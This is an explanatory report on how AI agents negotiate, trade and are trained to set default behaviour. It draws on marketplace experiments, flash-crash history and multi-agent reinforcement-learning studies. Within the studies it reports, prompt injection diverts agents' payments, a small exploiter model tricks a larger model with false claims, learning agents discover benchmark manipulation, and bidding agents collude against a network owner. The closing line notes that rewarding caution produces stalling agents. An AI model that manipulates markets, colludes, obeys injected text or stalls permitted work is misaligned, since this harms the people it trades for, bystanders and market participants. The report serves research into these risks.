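Warm agents closed more deals but claimed less value in each one. In negotiations with several issues to trade, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents claimed more per deal, and their deal rate didn't change significantly. An agent can have both traits, so it could be friendly in its wording and firm on price. The best all-round agent, which reached a deal 81% of the time, prepared thoroughly before each negotiation by working out its goals, its price range and what the counterpart probably wanted.

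GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and warmth may have helped partly because the model tends to agree with friendly messages. The benefit of thorough preparation seems more likely to carry over to newer models.

### Project Deal

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone.

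In two of the four parallel markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by the weaker model got worse deals. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Some of that $5.55 gap probably arose because the pairs traded different items. Comparing prices for the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given that the median item cost $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

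People didn't notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. An owner therefore can't judge an agent by how fair its deals feel.

Some participants asked for aggressive bargaining, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These requests had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid. Sellers who made them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. This fits the evidence that the opening number matters more than the tone. A model's training, including its developer's written instructions on dealing with other agents, may also outweigh a remark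 in an interview.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, though. Judging by the published p-values, aggressive instructions could have made buyers pay anywhere from about $3 less to $4.50 more per item, a range that includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The participants were also colleagues trading spare belongings, so few agents faced a counterpart that was trying to exploit them.

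### Taking the first offer

An agent can also lose by agreeing too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, and the businesses' agents replied with proposals. When customers' agents received several proposals, they chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never the third. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so it would gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

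Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the value customers got by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few of the businesses.

Bansal and colleagues also tested five kinds of manipulation: fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and a mild and a strong prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them, but GPT-4o and two small open models were not. Prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

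The manipulation results are probably the most outdated, since the newer models in the same test already resisted better. The tendency to take the first offer may have lasted longer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026) still describes leading models as fixating on the bids in front of them instead of investigating other candidates. In the experiments described above, the newest models whose results are reported by name are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger ones.

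A program can prevent hasty acceptance whatever the model's habits are. It could hold all offers until a set time, remove any that break the owner's requirements, and show the rest together in random order. The owner would occasionally lose a good offer that expires before then.

### Escrow and deposits

The counterpart may also agree to a good price and then fail to deliver. An owner can reduce this risk without learning anything about the counterpart's intentions.

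In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the seller has delivered. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. The two sides sign a formal contract, and software run by someone they both trust checks each action against it. The software releases the payment only when the provider's agent proves that the work is complete. It needs no further approval from the client, so the client can't refuse to pay for finished work.

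This suits work that a program can check, such as a data file that has to pass agreed tests. No program can prove that a crate contains working machine parts, so someone both sides trust has to inspect them.

A deposit makes cheating expensive but still possible. It deters a selfish counterpart if the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it is more than the gain from cheating. In the simulated marketplace in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an agent that breaks a contract must always pay its victim 6 points, twice the value of one traded unit. If only some cheats were caught, the same penalty would deter an agent from keeping a unit worth 3 points as long as it was caught more than half the time.

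### Ten steps of $100

Two agents can also split a deal into stages. Suppose a buyer wants ten batches of parts for $1,000 in total. If it pays everything in advance, it can lose $1,000, but if it pays $100 before each batch, it can lose only $100.

Staging also gives the seller a reason to continue. A seller that takes the first $100 and disappears saves $80 in costs but gives up $20 of profit on each of the nine remaining batches, or $180. By the seventh batch, only three more remain, so disappearing would save $80 and give up $60, leaving the seller $20 better off.

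A buyer that expects the seller to cheat on the seventh and last batch won't pay for it. The seller then has no future profit to protect at the sixth batch, so it would cheat on that one instead, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier batch. Real traders often cooperate anyway, because they care about their reputation or expect to trade again, but an agent shouldn't count on this with a stranger.

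Adding a deposit solves the problem. The seller never gains more than $80 by cheating on a single batch, so a deposit slightly above $80 deters cheating through the last batch. If the buyer paid the full $1,000 in advance, the deposit would have to be above $800. Splitting the deal into ten steps cuts the necessary deposit by a factor of ten.

Every stage has its own fees and delays, and some goods can't be split. Staging can also create a hold-up problem, in which one side takes advantage of the other's earlier commitment. A buyer that has redesigned its product around the first six batches is in a weak position if the seller then asks for $150 a batch. The agents should fix the price of every stage at the start.

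### Contracts that agents write themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could protect themselves by writing their own contracts. Two copies of a model played a board game in which they paid to cross coloured squares with chips of the same colour. One player had red chips and the other had blue, so on many boards they needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises.

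On average, the six models failed to honour 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 1% and the smallest Qwen model on 94%. Some failures may have been accidental, because a player could run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a language model turned the agreed terms into code that transferred the chips automatically, and the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a model decided at each move whether it applied.

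The difference between the two was clearest on boards where neither player could finish alone:

| | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but players with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many further trades, often saying that the contract made more trading unnecessary. The average contract covered only some of the squares they needed, so they usually still had to trade, and a vague agreement left them worse off than no agreement.

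Coded contracts mainly helped the weaker side. On boards where one player could finish alone, the dependent player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly, so a strong party may have little reason to sign. Results were much less even when players could instead trade points for finishing, with only one player receiving any points on 39% of those boards.

These were mostly small or older models playing against themselves, and all but one played each board only once per contract type. The rules of the game also covered everything that could happen, which a business contract can't do. The results are still a good argument for putting payments and delivery dates into code and leaving a person to settle whatever the code doesn't cover.

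### Using a neutral party

Agents can also let a mediator handle part of the deal. In *CoopEval* (2026), models propose mediators and vote on them, then decide whether to let the winning mediator act for them. A mediator can cooperate when both players delegate, and protect the delegating player when only one does. An agent that plans to honour a deal gives up nothing by using a mediator, unless there is a fee.

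A neutral party can improve a deal after the two sides have made it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) paired people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. Both sides accepted 87% of the time.

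The timing changes what each side can safely reveal. A buyer with an urgent product launch hides the deadline while the price is open, since the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can mention the deadline without risk, and the seller may want a quick sale too. The revised deals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

These negotiators were people, and some may have accepted because they trusted a neutral-sounding proposal, so the 87% doesn't directly measure value. Agents that meet often would also have to be sure the mediator didn't pass on their secrets for use in the next negotiation.

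### Approval limits

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent get its owner's explicit approval before any irreversible or high-value commitment. It also suggests cancellation periods for large deals, so that an owner can undo a bad one, although only as fast as a person can act.

The owner can estimate where to set the limit. If one deal in a hundred is a mistake that loses half its value, an unchecked deal loses 0.5% of its value on average. Checking is worthwhile for deals above $400 if it takes $2 worth of the owner's time and catches every mistake. A much lower limit would produce more requests than the owner could read properly.

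The limit should apply to the total an agent has committed to each counterpart. Otherwise the agent could make a $1,000 purchase in ten steps of $100 without asking the owner, and a dishonest counterpart could exploit this by splitting a bad deal into small pieces. If the owner doesn't answer before an offer expires, the agent should let the offer lapse and keep its own last price open.

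## Setting the default for a trading agent

A negotiating agent can bargain with one counterpart at a time, but a trading agent often has to offer the same price to everyone. A market maker, a firm or program that does this as a business, posts a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which it will sell (the ask). The gap between them, called the spread, is its income. Some of its counterparts trade only because they need cash or want to invest their savings. Others know something about the asset that the market maker doesn't, and it can't tell the two groups apart.

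Yielding here means trading at the counterpart's price. The cautious default is to hold firm by widening the spread or withdrawing quotes. This protects the market maker but can do a lot of harm to everyone else who needs to trade.

### The Glosten–Milgrom model

A market maker tends to lose on its trades with informed traders, because they buy only when its price is too low and sell only when the price is too high. Economists call this adverse selection. Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) showed how adverse selection produces a bid-ask spread.

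Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal chance. Of the traders who arrive, 20% know which. The other 80% know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. Each trades one share. The break-even ask is the average value of the share, given that somebody wants to buy it:

- If the share is worth $110, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, which is 20% + 40% = 60% of traders.
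- If it is worth $90, only half of the uninformed traders buy, which is 40%.
- The two values were equally likely beforehand, so a buy order means a 60% chance that the share is worth $110.
- Its average value is then 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = $102.

The same steps for a sell order give a bid of $98. At these quotes, the market maker gains $2 from each uninformed trader and loses $8 to each informed one. Over 100 trades, it gains 80 × $2 = $160 and loses 20 × $8 = $160. This is another case of the break-even belief, since trading is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting an uninformed trader is at least 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%.

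| Informed traders | Bid | Ask | Cost to an uninformed trader | Gain to an informed trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $98 | $102 | $2 | $8 |
| 50% | $95 | $105 | $5 | $5 |
| 100% | $90 | $110 | – | $0 |

In the last row trade stops, because the informed traders have nothing to gain and there is nobody else.

Because a market maker can't verify why anyone is trading, it charges everyone through the spread. Someone selling shares to pay for a new roof loses $2 because she can't prove that she isn't an insider. Competition doesn't remove this charge. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that in Glosten and Milgrom's model, a spread remains even when processing orders and holding stock cost nothing.

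Widening the spread can also make the problem worse, because it drives away the uninformed traders the market maker wants while the informed ones stay. If a $2 trading cost keeps away half of the 80 uninformed traders, informed traders make up 20 of the remaining 60, and the break-even quotes move to $96.67 and $103.33. If another 20 uninformed traders find that too expensive, half of those left are informed and the quotes move to $95 and $105.

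The agent can at least learn from its trades. After one buy order, its break-even quotes become $100 and $103.85. When buy orders outnumber sell orders by five, it estimates the share's value at $107.67. Informed traders therefore cause the agent losses but also give it information. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) examines this trade-off for market makers that learn.

Learning from orders goes wrong when uninformed traders act together. Four sell orders in a row lower the estimate to about $93.30, which is correct if the sellers decided independently. But if the sellers are four copies of one program reacting to the same false report, their orders carry no more information than a single copy's order, and the price falls anyway.

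### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell to about 9% down on the day, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the findings of the two US regulators that investigated, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares. They published their final report that September.

Markets were already nervous about Europe's economy. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having difficulty finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). A mutual fund company then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

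High-frequency firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling, often to one another. The official report found that in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. The programs were in a feedback loop, like the Amazon booksellers' pricing rules.

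At 2:45:28 pm the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

In the market for individual shares, many automated firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check the data and their losses. Some firms returned with wider spreads or smaller quantities, and others withdrew completely. Some orders were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

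Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 100 shares at $98, and the only other bid is a placeholder at one cent. Someone selling 500 shares gets $98 for each. If eight of the ten withdraw, the seller gets $98 for 200 shares and one cent for the other 300, or about $39 a share on average. Withdrawing is a sensible fallback for each firm, but many withdrawals together do much more harm than one alone, as when a whole robotaxi fleet stops at once.

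People still disagree about what caused the crash. The futures exchange, CME, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the algorithm was running. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders you intend to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, although the official report hadn't mentioned him. His spoofing can't be the whole explanation, because he had used the same method on other days without causing a crash.

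The role of the fast traders is also disputed. In a 2017 study of the futures trades, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency firms didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that not every automated trader withdrew from the futures market. The evidence of withdrawal is stronger for individual shares.

### Trading halts and kill switches

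A market maker that stays while others leave will face most of the selling. A trading halt avoids this by stopping everyone at once. After the crash, US exchanges adopted a pause for individual stocks called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large companies, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Under market-wide rules that took effect in 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 stops all stock trading for 15 minutes (unless it is late in the day), and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

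Halts delay people who have a good reason to trade, and some may rush to sell before one begins. Halts also work only if buyers come back. In 2010 they came back after a five-second halt, probably because nothing had happened to the companies themselves.

A kill switch stops trading by one firm or one agent. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require a way to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These controls matter because faulty software can lose money quickly. In August 2012, it cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC. A kill switch only cancels orders, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the shares the agent already holds.

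Regulators may add controls for AI. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the Bank of England was considering whether it needed guardrails that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

### Market-maker quoting duties

Regulators and exchanges can also require market makers to keep quoting. Since December 2010, US exchanges have required registered market makers to keep their quotes for large companies' shares within 8% of the best price. This rules out one-cent bids but allows a bid of $92 when the best is $100. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms with a market-making strategy to quote for at least half of the trading day, but exempt them in exceptional circumstances.

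An agent can meet a required quoting ratio and still be absent when others need it most, because a 30-minute crash takes up only about 6% of an 8.5-hour trading day. *Robust Market Making* (2025) trained a market maker to meet such a ratio while choosing when to quote, since quoting constantly can lose money. This is good for the firm, but it gives the agent a reason to use its permitted absences when market conditions are bad.

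A stricter duty would need funding. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the average profit per trade is the distance between each quote and $100, minus $10 times the share of informed traders. Suppose that share rises to 50% in a crisis and the duty limits the distance to $3. The market maker then loses $2 a trade. If one trade in ten happens in a crisis, it has to earn an extra 22 cents on each of the others, by quoting $97.78 and $102.22 in calm markets. Although the increase is small, firms without the duty can undercut those quotes, so an exchange may have to pay the firms that accept it.

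### How language models trade

Few financial firms have given AI agents broad autonomy so far. In an October survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy (summarised in Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Retail investors may be adopting agents faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the broker Robinhood.

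Early experiments were fairly reassuring. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a laboratory market where people tend to create bubbles, and the models mostly priced the asset near its true value. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models also herded less than people did. But Henning and colleagues found less variety in the models' strategies than in people's. Agents that don't copy one another can still all sell at once if they react to the same news in the same way.

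Wang and Saxena gave three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) 300 shares each to manage and showed them an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made these choices, each deciding once every four minutes. The fake report made the price fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in every run with 400.

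They also simulated a crash like the one in 2010, which began with a large outside sale. This table shows the average maximum fall with 400 DeepSeek agents and different controls.

| | After the fake report | After the outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents act only on reports that a second source confirms | 0.1% | 17.3% |
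| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents place no new orders for 10 minutes after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause never started after the fake report, because the selling took four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. The ten-minute freeze worked much better. It ran outside the language model, so it didn't have to wait for the model's output.

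When agents automatically sold at a 3% loss instead of stopping, 400 of 450 shocks became falls of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Forced selling also makes real falls worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes how some hedge funds amplified a sharp drop in AI-related shares after November's US elections by selling to reduce their borrowing.

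The simulation's "value traders" keep buying whenever the price is below the share's true value, however bad conditions get, but in the 2010 crash many of the firms that normally bought had left the market. The results are therefore good evidence for pausing agents that would otherwise sell, but they don't show that a market maker should pause. The simulated agents also made decisions at similar intervals. When the intervals instead varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

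There is much less evidence on whether AI market makers would keep quoting in a crisis. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation run with the Bank of England and other central banks, is studying language models as portfolio managers rather than as market makers.

### Manipulation by other agents

A trading agent that sells on bad news by default is very easy to exploit. In one of Wang and Saxena's runs, a fake report took the price from $100 to about $91. Without hacking any agents, someone who had borrowed and sold 10,000 shares beforehand could have made up to $90,000 by buying them back at the lowest price.

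Recognising old hoaxes offers little protection. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it saw a famous 2013 tweet falsely reporting that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. Luna did better on this hoax, usually holding and replying that the report needed confirmation.

Attackers can also use subtler methods. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which look-alike letters and hidden text in a single day's headlines cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. In another study, a rival changed the presentation of market data without changing any numbers, and the agent's pricing still shifted.

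Agents may learn to manipulate without being told to. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a learning agent, trained only to maximise profit, that discovered it could manipulate a financial benchmark. It also cites a study in which spoofing evaded improving detectors but became less effective as it did so. Detection can therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't catch everyone. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on informed AI speculators coordinating to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

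### Different defaults for investors and market makers

An agent that manages someone's savings should usually respond to doubt by pausing new orders and keeping what it holds. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, holding did better even when the bad news was true. After a real 8% loss of value, investors whose agents sold without controls ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. But a single agent that sold before all the others would presumably have done well, so each owner has a reason to switch the pause off. This is an argument for brokers to impose the pause on everyone.

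A pause also needs a trigger that rarely fires in calm markets. In those conditions, the ten-minute freeze stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour on average. A less sensitive trigger cut this to 0.2 and still prevented most of the damage.

A market-making agent should widen its spread and reduce its quantities in steps before it leaves the market. If it bids $95 for 10 shares that turn out to be worth $90, it loses $50, compared with $5,000 on 1,000 shares. A bid for ten shares won't stop a crash, but small bids from many firms are much better than none. Withdrawing completely makes sense when the agent's data or software is faulty, because its quotes would then be little better than guesses.

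Speed matters too, because a market maker is exposed to every price change before it can update its quotes. Wang and Saxena measured more than four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, a widely used language-model design. A model that slow shouldn't set quotes directly. It could adjust the limits of a faster program that widens the spread or cuts quantities without waiting for the model.

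## Training the default into an agent

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning instead of writing a default by hand. The agent tries different actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more frequent. The agent ends up with whichever default earned the most reward with its training partners, and those partners may not resemble the counterparts it meets after release.

### The mix of training partners

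Suppose 70% of an agent's training partners concede in the earlier sale (T = $8, R = $5, S = $2 and P = $0). Holding firm earns 0.7 × 8 = $5.60 on average and yielding earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = $4.10, so the agent learns to hold firm. If its owner then uses it in a market where only 30% concede, holding firm earns $2.40 on average, 50 cents less per deal than the $2.90 it would earn by yielding.

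Training also hides how close the choice was. The break-even belief is 0.4, so holding firm is 10 cents better if 42% of partners concede, and yielding is 10 cents better if 38% do. With enough training, an agent trained on the 42% pool will hold firm nearly every time, just like one trained on the 70% pool. Its behaviour won't show that a small drop in the share of partners who concede would make its default wrong.

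An agent can earn more in training if it sees a cue that identifies the market it is in. Suppose half the training deals come from the 70% market and half from the 30% market. An agent that sees the cue learns to hold firm in one market and yield in the other, and averages $4.25, compared with $4.00 for an agent that can't tell the markets apart and learns to hold firm in both. But the cue has to mean the same thing after release as it did in training.

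### Copying people

Imitation learning needs no reward. The developer records what people did and trains the agent to predict it, so the agent learns to copy those choices whether or not they would work for a machine.

Recordings of people often leave out what they were responding to. Suppose two drivers who meet at a junction use eye contact to settle who goes first, and each goes first half the time. The recordings show the cars but not the drivers' eyes, so the best prediction is that each car has a 50% probability of going. If two self-driving cars each act on this prediction independently, both will go in a quarter of encounters and both will wait in another quarter, though the human drivers never did either. Other drivers may also treat a car differently once they know that no person is driving it.

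Language models start out as imitators too, because developers first train them to predict human text. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that this gives them some cooperative habits. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the game's name and usual labels removed, every model began with a higher score than two purely greedy players would get, but the models lost these habits with further training.

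### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, with each copy maximising its own reward. This needs no human data, but the copies can settle on a convention that strangers don't share. Cars trained this way could equally learn that the car on the right goes first or that the car on the left does. If two companies train their cars separately and get opposite conventions, the cars will either both go or both wait when they meet.

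Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, shows how arbitrary the outcome of training can be. Two small learning programs played chicken repeatedly. Each scored 30 if both swerved and −30 if both went straight; if only one swerved, it scored 0 and the other scored 40. One learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve, and small differences in their random starting values decided which. Together they averaged 20 each. If one agent were picked at random from each of two separate runs and the two were paired, both would go straight a quarter of the time, and the average would fall to 10.

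Self-play in a prisoner's dilemma tends to make models greedy. Piche and colleagues trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three games, and all the models became greedy.

In Trust-and-Split, the most realistic game, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

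Both agents do best by telling the truth about their hands and giving every coin to the one with the winning hand, which earns each of them an average of 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins a round and averages 27.5 points. After self-play, the agents told each other their hands honestly but still demanded all the coins.

### Varied partners and trained exploiters

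A developer can instead train an agent to maximise its average reward over a varied population of partners. One easy source of variety is the agent's own past versions. Piche and colleagues used these as part of their training method for a bargaining game without messages. With the full method, agents averaged 111 points a round. Without the past versions they averaged 83, about what greedy agents get. But agents trained with past versions and without the method's main component (described below) still became greedy.

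Varied partners help only if they differ in the right way. Piche and colleagues also produced cooperative agents for Trust-and-Split by rewarding each agent for the two players' combined score. The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Greedy agent** | 50.6 | 27.5 |

The greedy agent does better in both columns, so no mix of these two partners would teach a self-interested agent to cooperate. It needs partners that treat it worse after it has been greedy.

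In adversarial training, the developer looks for an agent's weaknesses directly by freezing it and training an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it. The developer then adds the exploiter to the pool of partners and trains the agent again. Piche and colleagues used the first half of this procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. An exploiter with about a seventeenth as many parameters began to take advantage of it after roughly 50 training steps. The exploiter claimed, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Newer models may be harder to fool than these old ones, but the exploiter was small and found the trick without help.

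In the game of chicken, adversarial training can make a timid agent worse. An exploiter trained against a yielding agent learns to hold firm. If the developer then freezes that exploiter and trains the agent against it, the agent's best response is to keep yielding. Rewarding the exploiter for the agent's losses doesn't help, because holding firm also hurts a yielding agent the most. The agent can learn to resist only if the exploiter keeps learning too and training gives the agent credit for changing the exploiter's behaviour.

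### Opponent-aware learning

Opponent-aware learning gives that credit. Before each update, the algorithm estimates how the counterpart will next adjust its policy, then favours changes that steer that adjustment to the agent's benefit.

Hutter tested this with agents that could also predict each other's moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 10 each. Opponent-aware learners scored about 29 each, close to the 30 they would have scored if both had cooperated.

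The results were worse in Chicken, because each side prefers a different equilibrium. An agent can get its counterpart to yield by shifting its policy towards holding firm unconditionally. In one pairing, an agent that anticipated larger adjustments by its opponent averaged 33.0, while an opponent that anticipated smaller ones averaged 9.8. Anticipating too much backfired, however, and an agent with this setting at ten times the smaller value got 0 while its opponent got 40. When both agents used a cruder version of the algorithm with a high setting, each expected the other to give way, and both could end up going straight.

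An owner choosing among these settings would pick the one that beat the others, which creates a commitment race between training methods. If both owners did so, their agents would average about 21 each, compared with 30 each if both agents yielded.

Similar methods work on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested one on three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In one of the games, the trained agent averaged 2.98 points a round and held its opponent to 1.01. Giving an agent a summary of past rounds without the training did not produce this effect.

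### Language models that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues wanted an agent that neither exploits others nor lets others exploit it. They adapted an opponent-aware method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit each action gets in training. Leaving out some discounting, the credit is:

credit = A + β × B × H

A is how much better than average the action turned out for the agent, and B measures the same thing for the counterpart. H adds up the agent's recent results, with the latest counting most, and β sets the weight of the extra term. Training makes actions with positive credit more frequent. In this example, β is 1, and the agent loses 1 point by sharing while the counterpart gains 2.

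| Agent's recent results (H) | Action | A | B | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+3) | Share | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Good (+3) | Demand everything | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| Bad (−3) | Share | −1 | +2 | −7 |
| Bad (−3) | Demand everything | +1 | −2 | +7 |

The agent learns to be generous when the game has been going well and to retaliate when it hasn't. This is close to tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that rule. In one game, an agent retaliated in round 7 and resumed sharing in round 9, after its counterpart had.

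Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, eight times from different random starts and played 256 games per run. In Trust-and-Split:

| Advantage Alignment agent against | Its average | Counterpart's average |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| A greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| An unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, the trained agent lost only a little, whereas the unconditional cooperator got 17.5. When Piche and colleagues froze the trained agent and trained a new exploiter against it, the exploiter learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the simple prisoner's dilemma but not in the two more complex games.

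The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. A different model, Olmo3 7B, began producing garbled output in all three of its runs, though nobody had tuned the settings for it. Training also requires the counterpart's rewards, which a developer knows when it runs both sides but not when the other side belongs to a rival. All three games have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the results provide little evidence about chicken, where retaliating can cause a crash.

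### What the reward leaves out

A well-chosen set of partners won't help if the reward is wrong. The agent learns nothing from an outcome that doesn't affect its score.

| Missing from the reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Cross every time, because that adds no delay |
| Delays | Wait as long as there is any doubt |
| Failed deals | Demand $8 from everyone |
| The price of a deal | Accept any offer |

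A developer can easily leave failed deals out of an agent's training score by accident. If the score is the average profit on completed sales, holding firm scores $8 however many counterparts walk away. In the market where 30% concede, the owner gets only $2.40 per encounter. Rewarding the agent for reaching agreement instead favors conceding, since conceding always closes the sale. That might be one reason some language models concede too much.

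Even if the reward penalizes collisions, an agent may never experience one in training. Suppose one driver in 1,000 refuses to yield. A car that always crosses has a 61% chance of getting through 500 practice encounters without a crash, and would then learn that crossing is safe. The developer might respond by making one simulated driver in ten refuse. But with the earlier junction payoffs, the car should cross if one driver in 1,000 refuses and brake if one in ten does, so the extra practice would reverse the default. To avoid this, the developer can give each added encounter with a driver who refuses about a hundredth of the usual weight.

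Harm to bystanders is the hardest part to notice because the agents' own scores may look excellent. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Gemini agents bid over ten rounds for shares of a network's capacity, with each share proportional to the agent's bid. When the bids were equal, each agent got half the capacity, worth 1 to it, and paid its bid. Each therefore gained 0.5 when both bid 0.5, and 0.9 when both bid 0.1. After being told in a prompt that everyone gains if all the bids fall together, the agents lowered their bids and got close to the best joint result.

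Yao and colleagues present this as cooperation, which it is for the agents. However, the network's owner would collect 0.2 instead of 1.0, and bidders who do this in a real auction may be breaking the law. A reward based only on the agents' combined score will favour collusion as readily as honest cooperation, so the designer has to decide before training starts whose losses count.

### Why rewarding caution causes stalling

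A developer who worries about missing harms may add a general reward for caution, but an agent that does nothing usually looks cautious.

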